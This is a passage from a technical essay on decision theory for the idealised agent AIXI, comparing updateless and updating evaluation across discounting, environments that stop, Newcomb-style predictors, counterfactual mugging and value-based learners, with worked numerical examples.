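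The sliding form of hyperbolic discounting can cause reversals. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an agent that knew its environment and could, at each step, take a reward of 4 or continue along a six-step route to a reward of 1,000. With geometric discounting, the agent never broke its plan. With hyperbolic discounting, at one of the eleven settings tested, it planned at every step to take the 4 immediately and start the route at the next step. It broke its plan 200 times in 200 steps and earned 792 instead of the possible 33,000. The other ten settings produced no reversals, so inconsistent weights don't always cause them.

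An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for the change, but it may still do worse than an agent that commits to a policy in advance. In another example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can take an immediate reward, or it can wait and later choose between two continuations. By its initial weights, the immediate reward is worth 8 and the continuations are worth 9 and 5. If the agent waits, its weights will have changed by the time it chooses, and it will prefer the continuation worth 5. An agent that doesn't foresee this waits and gets 5, while one that does takes the 8. Only an agent that follows the policy it chose in advance gets 9.

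Small inconsistencies do limited damage. Define the loss as the value of the initial plan minus the value of what the agent will really do, both by the first set of weights. Lattimore and Hutter prove that

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \varepsilon + D(d^1, d^t) + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} D(d^k, d^{k+1}).$$

$D$ is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights over the steps that both cover, and $t$ is the first step from which the initial plan expects at most $\varepsilon$ more reward. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore pose little danger. But the differences accumulate: if every two sets of weights differ by $\delta$, the loss in some environments is nearly $(t-2)\delta$, while the bound is about $(t+1)\delta$.

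Discounting also helps ensure that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that an immortal agent that does not discount may have none. In their example, the agent receives $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$, so it is always better to wait one more step. The agent's preferences never change, but no policy ranks highest in the updateless ranking. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* excludes such cases by assuming finite sets of actions and percepts, bounded rewards, and discount weights with a finite sum. Rewards after a late enough step then make almost no difference, so we can extend the proof from a finite lifetime to an infinite one.

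### Environments that stop

AIXI's prior has to include programs that stop producing percepts, since no algorithm can identify all the programs that keep going. The question is how to value a run of percepts that breaks off, and the literature contains two answers. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, the recursive value of a policy is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{e_{1:k}} r_k\; \nu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}),$$

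and its iterative value is

$$\sum_{e_{1:m}} (r_1 + \dots + r_m)\; \nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}).$$

The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it, whereas the iterative value multiplies the total by the probability that percepts last until step $m$. Under the iterative value, rewards received in a run that stops before step $m$ therefore don't count.

*On the Computability of AIXI* illustrates the difference with a choice between two actions. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action $\beta$ gives a small reward, say 0.1, and the environment continues forever without further reward. The recursive value is 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.1 for $\beta$. The iterative value of $\alpha$ is 0, so an agent using it takes $\beta$ and receives 0.1 instead of 1.

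Hutter's expectimax formula defines value iteratively, whereas the proof's backward induction uses recursive values. The proof could ignore this difference because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, the two definitions differ only for semimeasures. AIXI's own prior is a semimeasure, so we have to check the equivalence under each definition.

The recursive value preserves the equivalence. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They assign all of it to an added "death" percept, which has reward 0 and repeats forever. The new environment's probabilities sum to one and every policy has the same value as before, so the proof applies unchanged.

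Their results also show that whenever AIXI survives a step at which the true environment might have ended, its posterior shifts towards a version of that environment that never ends. Along the path it follows, its estimated chance of dying falls to zero, even if the danger is real. The plan made at the start already covers what to do after a long survival, so this shift gives the agent no reason to become bolder than it had planned.

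The equivalence does not hold under the iterative value. Suppose an agent lives for two steps and receives a reward of 1 at the first, whatever it does. At the second step, it can choose a safe action that gives a reward of 0.4, or a risky one that gives a reward of 1 with probability one half and otherwise ends the environment without a percept.

| Second action | Recursive, from the start | Recursive, after step 1 | Iterative, from the start | Iterative, after step 1 |
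|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Gamble | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With recursive values, the agent prefers to gamble both before and after the first step, but with iterative values it plans to play safe and then gambles. When the agent evaluates the gamble from the start using iterative values, an early end also wipes out the reward of 1 from the first step, which makes the gamble unattractive. After that step, the formula counts only future rewards, so the agent ignores that loss. No policy has the highest iterative value at both points.

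The agent could restore consistency by continuing to count the first reward. After step 1, the gamble would then still be worth 1.0 and the safe action 1.4. Moghimi and colleagues do something similar for agents that care about the risk in their total reward as well as its average. Such an agent cannot rank its options by future rewards alone, so their method keeps a running record of past rewards.

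Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance instead, meaning that percepts may continue but the agent has no probabilities for them. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, each dividing the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected utility over this set, which Wyeth and Hutter compute with the Choquet integral.

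If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation after the interaction ends gives 0 forever, so the pessimistic value equals the recursive value. Otherwise the two values can differ. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives a reward of 2. Rewards at step $t$ have weight $2^{-t}$. Under the recursive value, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. Under the pessimistic value, the worst continuation after the interaction ends gives a reward of 1 at every step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3.

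Judging by the worst case led to the reversal in Grünwald and Halpern's coin example, but it causes none here. Wyeth and Hutter state that, with probability one, a policy with the highest pessimistic value at the start stays optimal at all later times. The worst continuation of each broken-off history does not depend on what the agent does elsewhere, so the pessimistic value is an ordinary expected utility under a single probability distribution, with each broken-off history assigned the utility of its worst continuation. The updating agent must still apply this utility to the whole history, including the part already past.

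### Unreached histories and ties

The exception for events of probability zero applies to ordinary AIXI too, because a policy's expected utility under the prior doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes at histories it cannot reach. AIXI's mixture gives every finite sequence of percepts some probability, because some program outputs it, so a policy cannot reach a history only if it would take different actions from those in the history.

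The best policy in the two-button example starts with the risky button. One version of this policy would press the risky button second if it had pressed the safe one first. That second press would be a mistake, worth 0.3 instead of 0.4, but the policy still scores the full 0.88 because it never starts with the safe button.

A policy with the highest value at the start is therefore sure to act optimally only at the histories it can reach, whereas AIXI's definition requires optimal actions at every history. The difference would matter if a fault made the agent press the wrong button. It also matters for the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. This measure scores a policy only by its value at the empty history, as Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), so a policy could get the top score and still have no sensible response to its own mistakes.

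The guarantee is weaker for policies that are only nearly optimal, even at histories they can reach. Suppose a policy loses 0.5 at a history with probability 0.01. Its prior value falls by only 0.005, so it can be within 0.01 of the best value at the start and still fall 0.5 short at that history.

If two actions at a history tie for the highest value, the updateless agent may take one and the updating agent the other, with the same expected reward. The equivalence therefore concerns the set of best actions, and the agents need a shared tie-breaking rule to behave identically. The choice of rule doesn't affect expected reward for an agent with consistent preferences, but Lattimore and Hutter warn that it can for an agent whose discounting is inconsistent.

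In an extreme case, every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture with this property for an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of $m$ steps. The underlying machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so the percepts do not depend on the actions. The equivalence still holds, but it does not determine what the agent will do. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

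### The conditions

With the requirements of the original proof included, updateless and updating evaluation recommend the same actions under these conditions:

- Each percept depends only on the history and the latest action. It does not depend on the rest of the policy.
- The agent has perfect recall, so it never faces two decision points with the same information. Copies of the agent can violate this.
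- The agent has a single prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and treats its own actions as inputs, not as evidence.
- The agent maximizes expected utility, and its later discount weights are a rescaling of its first ones.
- A best policy exists. Finite sets of actions and percepts and bounded rewards guarantee this, together with a fixed lifetime or discount weights that have a finite sum.
- If percepts can stop, the agent uses the recursive value, or else applies one fixed utility function to whole histories, including the rewards already received.
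- The comparison covers only histories that the policy reaches with positive probability, and both agents break ties by the same rule.

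## Which predictors can AIXI already handle?

The condition that each percept depends only on the history and the latest action excludes only some predictors. A predictor may respond to a forecast of the agent's choice and still produce percepts with the same probabilities as an environment that meets this condition. AIXI then needs no changes, and updateless and updating evaluation still agree.

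### A test for predictors

Take a policy-dependent environment, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t, \pi)$, and consider only deterministic policies. Say that a policy fits a history if it would take every action in that history on receiving the percepts that came before it. The environment passes the test if

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t, \pi) = \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t, \pi')$$

for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that fit $h_{<t} a_t$. In words, policies that have taken the same actions so far must face the same percept probabilities now, however much they differ elsewhere.

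We can replace any environment $\nu$ that passes the test with an action-dependent one, $\tilde{\nu}$. For each history $h_{<t}$ and action $a_t$, pick a deterministic policy that fits them and let $\tilde{\nu}(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ be the percept probability in $\nu$ under that policy. Such a policy always exists, because one policy plays $a_1, \dots, a_t$ in order whatever it observes. Since $\nu$ passes the test, every policy that fits gives the same probability. An agent with policy $\pi$ only reaches histories that $\pi$ fits, so it faces the same probabilities in $\tilde{\nu}$ as in $\nu$ at every step. Every complete history therefore has the same probability in both environments, and so each deterministic policy has the same value in both.

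The test is also necessary. If two policies can both reach a history and then face different percept probabilities after the same action, no function of the history and the action can match both sets of probabilities.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that AIXI can't already handle. After each action, the environment simulates the agent on an altered history in which all rewards were zero. The reward is 1 if the simulated agent takes the same action as the real one, and −1 otherwise. Two agents can behave identically in the real history and still receive different rewards, because they would have behaved differently in the altered one.

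### Predictors that use a track record

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent chooses between taking only an opaque box and taking both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds \$1,000. The opaque box holds \$1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both ("two-boxing").

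Suppose the game is repeated and the predictor always predicts the agent's action from the previous round. This predictor passes the test because policies that fit the same history have the same past actions, so they receive the same prediction. Any other predictor that extrapolates from past actions also passes, however sophisticated its statistics.

One-boxing in one round costs the agent \$1,000 but puts \$1,000,000 in the next round's opaque box. If there are ten rounds and the first box is full, the best policy is to one-box nine times and then two-box, for a total of \$10,001,000. Two-boxing every time earns \$1,010,000. An agent that updates after every round finds the best policy by ordinary planning, as it would with any investment that pays off later.

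### The opaque box

Now suppose the predictor forecasts the present choice itself, perhaps by examining the agent's program. The prediction comes before the choice, but the agent sees what is in the opaque box only afterwards, when its choice is already part of the history. Any two deterministic policies that fit this history make the same choice, so an accurate predictor fills the box the same way for both. This case therefore passes the test, and in the replacement environment one-boxing yields \$1,000,000 and two-boxing yields \$1,000.

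Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, make the same point about most versions of the problem. If the predictor forecasts the act with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, an ordinary Markov decision process can model the game. With accuracy $\alpha$, one-boxing is better when

$$\alpha \times 1{,}000{,}000 > (1 - \alpha) \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000,$$

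which means an accuracy above 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues argue that predictors who do somewhat better than chance are common, and mention employers who judge whether an employee will be trustworthy and parents who guess what their children intend.

The predictor's accuracy must not depend on the rest of the policy, though. A predictor that reads simple policies more reliably than complicated ones fails the test, because the box could then be full with different probabilities for two policies that both one-box. A transparent second box also fails, because the agent would see the contents before acting.

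The test concerns only the percepts, not how the predictor works. AIXI is not computable, so no program could predict it perfectly in every situation. But the replacement environment is a very short program, and AIXI's mixture includes it.

### One round or many

The mixture also includes environments in which the contents of the opaque box are fixed independently of the act. Let $p$ be the agent's weight on the linked environment, where one-boxing gives a full box and two-boxing an empty one. The remaining weight, $1-p$, goes to fixed environments, in which the box is full with probability $q$ whatever the agent does. For a single round, the expected payoffs are

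$$\text{one-box: } \; p \times 1{,}000{,}000 + (1-p)\, q \times 1{,}000{,}000,$$
$$\text{two-box: } \; 1{,}000 + (1-p)\, q \times 1{,}000{,}000.$$

The terms with $q$ cancel, so AIXI one-boxes if $p$ is greater than 0.001. If each hypothesis had one program and both programs explained the past equally well, AIXI would one-box as long as the linked program was at most nine bits longer than the other. At ten bits, the linked program's relative weight is 1/1,024, and AIXI would two-box.

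It is hard to say which side of this line AIXI would fall on. A program that simulates the physical world step by step would naturally fix the contents when the predictor fills the box, before the program reads AIXI's action. This favours the fixed hypothesis. But a program can also leave the contents undetermined until the action arrives, and no percept will contradict it, because nobody looks into the box earlier.

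AIXI could not tell which hypothesis is right by watching the predictor succeed with a thousand other players. A program can simulate those players along with the predictor, so both hypotheses can explain the players' results. The hypotheses differ only in what happens when AIXI's own action, which comes from outside the program, changes. The one-shot answer therefore depends on the programming language used to define the prior and on AIXI's experience.

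Repetition helps because AIXI can experiment. Let the rival hypothesis be that the box is always empty, and suppose that there are $n$ rounds. Never one-boxing earns $1{,}000n$ under either hypothesis. One-boxing in the first round reveals which hypothesis is true. It leads to a total of $1{,}000{,}000n$ in the linked environment and $1{,}000(n-1)$ in the other, so it is worth trying if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1}{999\,n}.$$

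With 1,000 rounds, odds of about one in a million are enough, and the linked program can be 19 bits longer than its rival instead of nine. If the odds are lower, AIXI two-boxes in every round and never learns what one-boxing would have earned.

### Causal or evidential?

Commentators disagree about whether AIXI follows causal or evidential decision theory, the two standard answers to Newcomb's problem. The evidential theory treats an act as evidence, as in the kitten example, and the causal theory treats it as an intervention. With $s$ for the hidden state, here the contents of the box, Everitt and colleagues write the probability of a percept $e$ after an act $a$ in these two ways, the evidential one first:

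$$P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid a), \qquad P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\, P(s).$$

Suppose the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty and the predictor is 99% accurate. The evidential formula gives an expected payoff of \$990,000 for one-boxing and \$11,000 for two-boxing. The causal formula gives \$500,000 and \$501,000, because taking the second box adds \$1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

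According to Everitt and colleagues, these formulas belong to "physicalistic" models, in which the agent is part of the environment and the hidden state can influence the agent's actions. A "dualistic" model, such as Hutter's tape model, separates the agent from the environment and starts with a given probability distribution $P_a$ over percepts for each action $a$. Putting Newcomb's problem in dualistic form therefore requires specifying $P_a$. The agent one-boxes if $P_a$ is $P(\cdot \mid a)$ and two-boxes if it is $P(\cdot \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$.

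AIXI is dualistic, so each environment in its mixture specifies its own $P_a$. The linked environment uses the evidential probabilities for a perfect predictor. An even mixture of "always full" and "always empty" gives the causal probabilities, because considering an action does not change AIXI's weights on the two. The weight $p$ in the one-shot calculation therefore determines which answer AIXI gives.

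In another sense, AIXI is causal. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI's mixture "explicitly causal" and contrasts it with joint AIXI, a variant that predicts actions and percepts as one sequence. When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted it. In Newcomb's problem, considering one-boxing would therefore favour programs in which the predictor foresaw one-boxing and filled the box.

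This evidential variant may learn less reliably. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, its mixture never learns an environment in which each percept copies the latest action. An adversary would have to pick these actions, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities sum to one restores learning in deterministic environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also adopts an evidential theory, partly because it allows agents to cooperate in ways that causal agents can't, and partly because today's foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions.

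Over several time steps, the difference between the theories remains confined to the latest action. Everitt and colleagues show that the two kinds of agent predict the next percept as follows:

$$\text{action-evidential: } \; \sum_s \mu(s \mid h_{<t} a_t)\, \mu(e_t \mid s, h_{<t} a_t),$$
$$\text{causal: } \; \sum_s \mu(s \mid h_{<t})\, \mu(e_t \mid s, h_{<t} a_t).$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's model of the environment. In one of their examples, the agent can first pay \$300,000 for a contract that fines it \$2,000 for two-boxing. Evidential agents decline, because they will one-box anyway. A causal agent signs if the prediction has not yet been made, because the fine will make one-boxing its better option and the predictor will foresee this. It then ends up with \$700,000 instead of \$1,000. For AIXI, signing is an action in the history, so the box contents can depend on the signature even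 in an environment that fixes them before the final choice.

The causal answer also depends on how one writes the model. Everitt and colleagues show that merging all the hidden states into one and treating the remaining uncertainty as chance leaves the probability of every action and percept unchanged. The causal agent then takes one box, as the action-evidential agent does. They leave open which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. AIXI's prior has the same ambiguity, because the linked environment is the merged version of the fixed ones.

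The source of the rewards also matters. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer who calculates the expected utility of each action. The agent's behaviour then depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. For example, if the overseer has not seen inside the box and calculates expected utility by the evidential formula, an agent can learn to one-box because one-boxing gets the higher score.

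### Predictors that read probabilities

A harmless predictor can become policy-dependent if the agent decides by tossing a coin. This doesn't happen if the predictor can foresee how the coin will land. But a predictor that has only the agent's source code may be able to compute only the odds, not the result.

Bell and colleagues model Newcomb's problem in this way. Let $x$ be the probability with which the agent one-boxes. The opaque box contains 10 with probability $x$ and is otherwise empty, and two-boxing adds 5. The expected reward is

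$$x \times 10x + (1-x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,$$

so always one-boxing is best. Yet for any fixed $x$, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. Two agents with $x = 0.9$ and $x = 0.1$ may both happen to one-box, and the first is nine times as likely to find the box full. The same history and action lead to different percept probabilities, so the test fails once we include randomised policies.

AIXI with a fixed tie-breaking rule never randomises, so its action probabilities are always 0 or 1. A predictor that reads them can determine the act, so AIXI can still handle the opaque problem. But AIXI can miss rewards that only a randomising agent could get. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find it. In Bell and colleagues' version, the agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise.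 An agent that picks Damascus with probability $x$ expects $20x(1-x)$, which is 5 if it flips a fair coin and 0 if it always picks the same city. AIXI can learn that it gets 0 in either city, as every deterministic policy does.

We can bring such a problem back into the action-dependent framework by making the choice of odds the action and the coin toss part of the environment. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that works similarly. It compares a finite set of candidate policies, including randomised ones, and passes both its policy and its sampled action to the environment. In their Newcomb game, the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor predicts one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box holds 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability $x$, a predictor with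 accuracy $\alpha$ predicts one-boxing with probability $x(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha)$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 therefore adds $10(2\alpha - 1)$ to the expected payoff from the opaque box and loses the 1 in the transparent box, so one-boxing is best when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold, though it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start and had nothing to learn.

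### Hoang's impossibility theorem

A predictor could also read the agent's beliefs about what the agent will do. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) divides an agent into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs by Bayes' rule, and a decision system, which acts. The epistemic system is uncertain what the decision system will do, so it gives every option a positive probability. A decision is counterfactually bad if the expected reward conditional on some other decision is higher.

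Theorem 1 states that, for any number of options $n$, there is a problem in which every such agent gives a probability of at least $1 - 1/n$ to making a counterfactually bad decision. The proof uses $n$ opaque boxes, of which the agent must choose one:

1. The predictor has the same data and prior as the epistemic system, so it can compute the probability that the epistemic system gives to each choice.
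2. These $n$ probabilities add up to one, so at least one of them is no greater than $1/n$. The predictor puts a reward of 1 in the first box for which this is true and leaves the others empty.
3. The epistemic system knows the rule and can work out which box holds the reward. Choosing any other box is counterfactually bad, and the probability that the agent will do so is at least $1 - 1/n$.

For example, with three boxes and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward goes into the second box, and the agent is 70% sure that it will choose the wrong box. If the epistemic system came to predict that the agent would choose the second box, the reward would go into a different box. Hoang concludes that a decision algorithm may satisfy counterfactual optimisation in some problems, but that no algorithm can guarantee it in all of them.

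AIXI escapes the theorem because its framework makes the reward for an act independent of how probable the agent thought the act was. For an act $X$ and any two probabilities $p$ and $q$, Hoang writes this as

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid X \wedge \mathbb{P}[X] = p] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid X \wedge \mathbb{P}[X] = q].$$

The three-box problem violates this equation, since a box pays only if the agent thought it was unlikely to choose that box. AIXI's mixture assigns no probabilities to AIXI's own actions. Hoang considers this restriction unrealistic. Others can study an agent that is part of their world and exploit what they find.

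Hoang also analyses a Newcomb predictor that has all the agent's data and more. From this data, the predictor calculates a probability $\omega$ that the agent will one-box, and then fills the opaque box with probability $\omega$. The agent does not know $\omega$, but its average, $\bar{\omega}$, equals the agent's own probability of one-boxing. By Bayes' rule, one-boxing raises the expected chance of a full box, compared with two-boxing, by

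$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\omega)}{\bar{\omega}(1 - \bar{\omega})}.$$

The fraction is 0 if the agent thinks the predictor knows nothing extra, because $\omega$ then has no variance, and 1 if it thinks the predictor is certain of the choice. With the usual payoffs, two-boxing is better below 0.001 and one-boxing is better above it. A predictor whose extra data moved its estimate only from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 would give a fraction of 0.04, which is worth \$40,000 to a one-boxer.

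### Learners that assign values to actions

Many practical reinforcement learning systems do not model their environment. They keep a running estimate of the future reward for each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues ask how these "value-based" learners behave when the environment depends on their action probabilities. In their example, a trial in which a self-driving car drives carefully on random days may favour careful driving, because other drivers do not know which days those are. Once people know that every such car is careful, they may cut in front of it more often.

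Bell and colleagues' main result is a proof that any policy a value-based learner settles on must be "ratifiable". A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows this policy. The result requires that the learner eventually takes the actions with the highest estimated values and that its estimates become accurate, which generally means it must keep trying every action.

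In their Newcomb game, this rules out the best policy. Suppose a learner almost always one-boxes but occasionally two-boxes to explore. The predictor sees this policy and almost always fills the opaque box, so two-boxing earns about 15 and one-boxing about 10. The learner then raises its estimate for two-boxing and does it more often, so the predictor fills the box less often. The only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which earns 5, while always one-boxing would earn 10.

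The same game does not mislead AIXI in this way. When AIXI two-boxes as an experiment, its policy prescribes two-boxing with certainty, so the predictor leaves the box empty and AIXI learns what two-boxing earns. Value-based learners can also do well if the predictor's forecast matches the action they take. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that simple, unmodified learners in a robot version of Newcomb's problem settled on the action with the highest expected utility.

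In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose between the cities by flipping a fair coin, which is also the best policy. A learner that takes its favourite action except for a shrinking share of random exploration never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it cannot converge. Bell and colleagues had more success with "softmax" learners, which choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated values. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, these learners reliably found the best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, provided their randomness decreased slowly enough.

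## When do updateless and updating choices come apart?

Updateless and updating choices can differ when the environment depends on what the agent would do at histories other than the one it is in. The proof that the two methods agree relied on changes to the plan at a history $h$ affecting neither the chance of reaching $h$ nor the value from histories that don't pass through $h$. If percepts can depend on the policy, such a change can affect either one.

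For a policy $\pi$, let $E^{\pi}$ be the value from histories that miss $h$, $P^{\pi}(h)$ the probability of reaching $h$, and $T^{\pi}(h)$ the expected total reward given $h$. If $\pi'$ differs from $\pi$ only at $h$ and the histories that continue it, the difference in prior value is

$$V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi} = \underbrace{E^{\pi'} - E^{\pi}}_{\text{change elsewhere}} + \underbrace{\big(P^{\pi'}(h) - P^{\pi}(h)\big)\, T^{\pi'}(h)}_{\text{change in the chance of } h} + \underbrace{P^{\pi}(h)\,\big(T^{\pi'}(h) - T^{\pi}(h)\big)}_{\text{change at } h}.$$

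In an action-dependent environment, the first two terms are zero. An agent that has reached $h$ and updated considers only the third. In other environments, if the first two terms are large enough and have the opposite sign to the third, the agent will reject the policy it ranked highest in advance.

The Bellman optimality equation, the recursion behind the backward induction, fails for the same reason. Bell and colleagues point out that the best policy in their Newcomb game does not satisfy it. They also observe that the best policy can depend on the probabilities of the starting states. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is best from every starting state, so those probabilities don't matter.

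### A prize on the other side of the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the choice at $h$ changes the payoffs elsewhere. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It tells the agent that the coin landed tails and asks for \$100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent \$10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent knew nothing about the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

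In advance, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950,$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Let $h$ be the history in which the coin lands tails and Omega asks for the money. Its probability is one half under both policies, so the middle term of the formula is zero. Switching from refusing to paying adds \$5,000 elsewhere and subtracts \$50 at $h$. After tails, an updating agent compares a loss of \$100 with no loss, and refuses.

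According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay. The agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying can neither cause it to receive the prize nor be evidence that it will. Updateless decision theory recommends paying, because the decision affects what happens under both outcomes of the coin flip.

Omega does not have to be a good predictor for this to hold. If its forecast is correct with probability $p$, a payer receives the prize on heads with probability $p$ and a refuser receives it with probability $1-p$. Paying is better in advance if

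$$(2p - 1) \times 10{,}000 > 100,$$

which means $p > 0.505$.

Most people who might make such an offer would be frauds. Suppose a fraction $q$ of muggers are honest and perfectly accurate, while the rest toss the coin and ask for money on tails but never pay on heads. Judged before the toss, a policy of paying is then better if $q \times 10{,}000 > 100$, which means more than 1 in 100 muggers must be honest. If the frauds skip the toss and always ask for money, the threshold rises to about 1 in 50.

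The best policy also depends on the coin's odds, even after the coin has landed. If the coin lands heads with probability $x$, the agent should plan to pay if $10{,}000x > 100(1-x)$, or $x > 1/101$. Two agents could therefore see the same tails, hear the same request and know the same rules, yet have different best policies because their coins had different biases. Bell and colleagues describe this dependence on starting odds.

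A commenter on Nesov's post adds a second predictor, No-mega, which gives \$10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let $r$ be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4{,}950(1-r)$ and refusing is worth $10{,}000r$, so paying is better if $r$ is below about 0.33. An agent that updates on meeting Omega drops No-mega from its calculation, while an updateless agent still counts it because No-mega's payment depends on what the agent does when it meets Omega.

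### A box that is full only for agents who hold back

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits to Gary Drescher, the agent's choice at $h$ changes the probability of reaching $h$. The agent can see into both boxes. One holds \$1,000. The other holds \$1,000,000 if the predictor expects that the agent would leave the \$1,000 behind on seeing the \$1,000,000, and is empty otherwise.

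As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes, the prediction depends only on what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. An agent that finds the second box empty can therefore take the \$1,000 without affecting the prediction. This leaves only two policies to compare. Both take the \$1,000 when the second box is empty, but when it is full, one leaves the \$1,000 and the other takes it.

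With a perfect predictor, the first policy earns \$1,000,000 and the second earns \$1,000. But an agent that has already seen the full box gets \$1,001,000 if it also takes the \$1,000 and \$1,000,000 if it doesn't, so an agent that updates takes both boxes.

Updateless and updating choices disagree even when the predictor is imperfect, so the earlier proof's exception for histories that a policy never reaches does not explain the disagreement. That exception applies when the predictor is perfect, because an agent that would take both boxes then never sees a full box. The table gives the contributions to each policy's prior value, in dollars, when the predictor is right 99% of the time.

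| Policy when the box is full | Earned when the box is full | Earned when the box is empty | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the \$1,000 | 990,000 | 10 | 990,010 |
| Take both | 10,010 | 990 | 11,000 |

Switching from taking the \$1,000 beside a full box to leaving it raises the prior value by \$979,010. The greater chance of seeing a full box adds \$980,000, and the smaller chance of collecting \$1,000 beside an empty box subtracts \$980. Leaving the \$1,000 beside a full box subtracts only \$10, because an agent that takes both rarely sees a full box. Once an updating agent sees a full box, it considers only the \$1,000. Leaving the \$1,000 has the higher prior value whenever the predictor is more than about 50.03% accurate.

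Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as one from Derek Parfit, in which a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take the traveller to the city only in return for a promise to pay \$1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying. But a traveller who would not pay cannot honestly promise to, so the driver will probably leave that traveller behind.

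Many people think that the traveller should pay but that an agent facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the cases differently because of how they are framed. The traveller's story emphasizes death in the desert, while the other emphasizes the visible \$1,000, and cheating a rescuer also seems immoral. These differences don't affect the calculation, so intuitions about the two cases are weak evidence about which choice is rational.

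### Why AIXI refuses the mugger

AIXI would refuse Omega even if it chose its whole policy in advance. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating them. After heads, the environment has received the agent's action on that side of the coin, but not the action it would have taken on the other side.

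Some environments in AIXI's mixture pay \$10,000 after heads and others do not. None of them makes the payment depend on the agent's choice after tails. Let $c$ be the overall probability that the mixture assigns to the payment after heads. The prior values of the two policies are

$$\text{pay: } \; 0.5 \times 10{,}000\,c - 50, \qquad \text{refuse: } \; 0.5 \times 10{,}000\,c.$$

Refusing is better by \$50 for every value of $c$. Even if AIXI were certain of the payment, it would expect to receive it whether or not it was the kind of agent that pays.

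Changing the hypotheses without changing the method of evaluation makes no difference either. An agent could fully understand Omega's rule and still refuse after tails, because it updates on the coin. The agent pays only if its hypotheses include the rule and it ranks policies by the prior:

| Hypotheses | Updating evaluation | Updateless evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Action-dependent only, as in AIXI | Refuse | Refuse |
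| Includes Omega's rule | Refuse | Pay |

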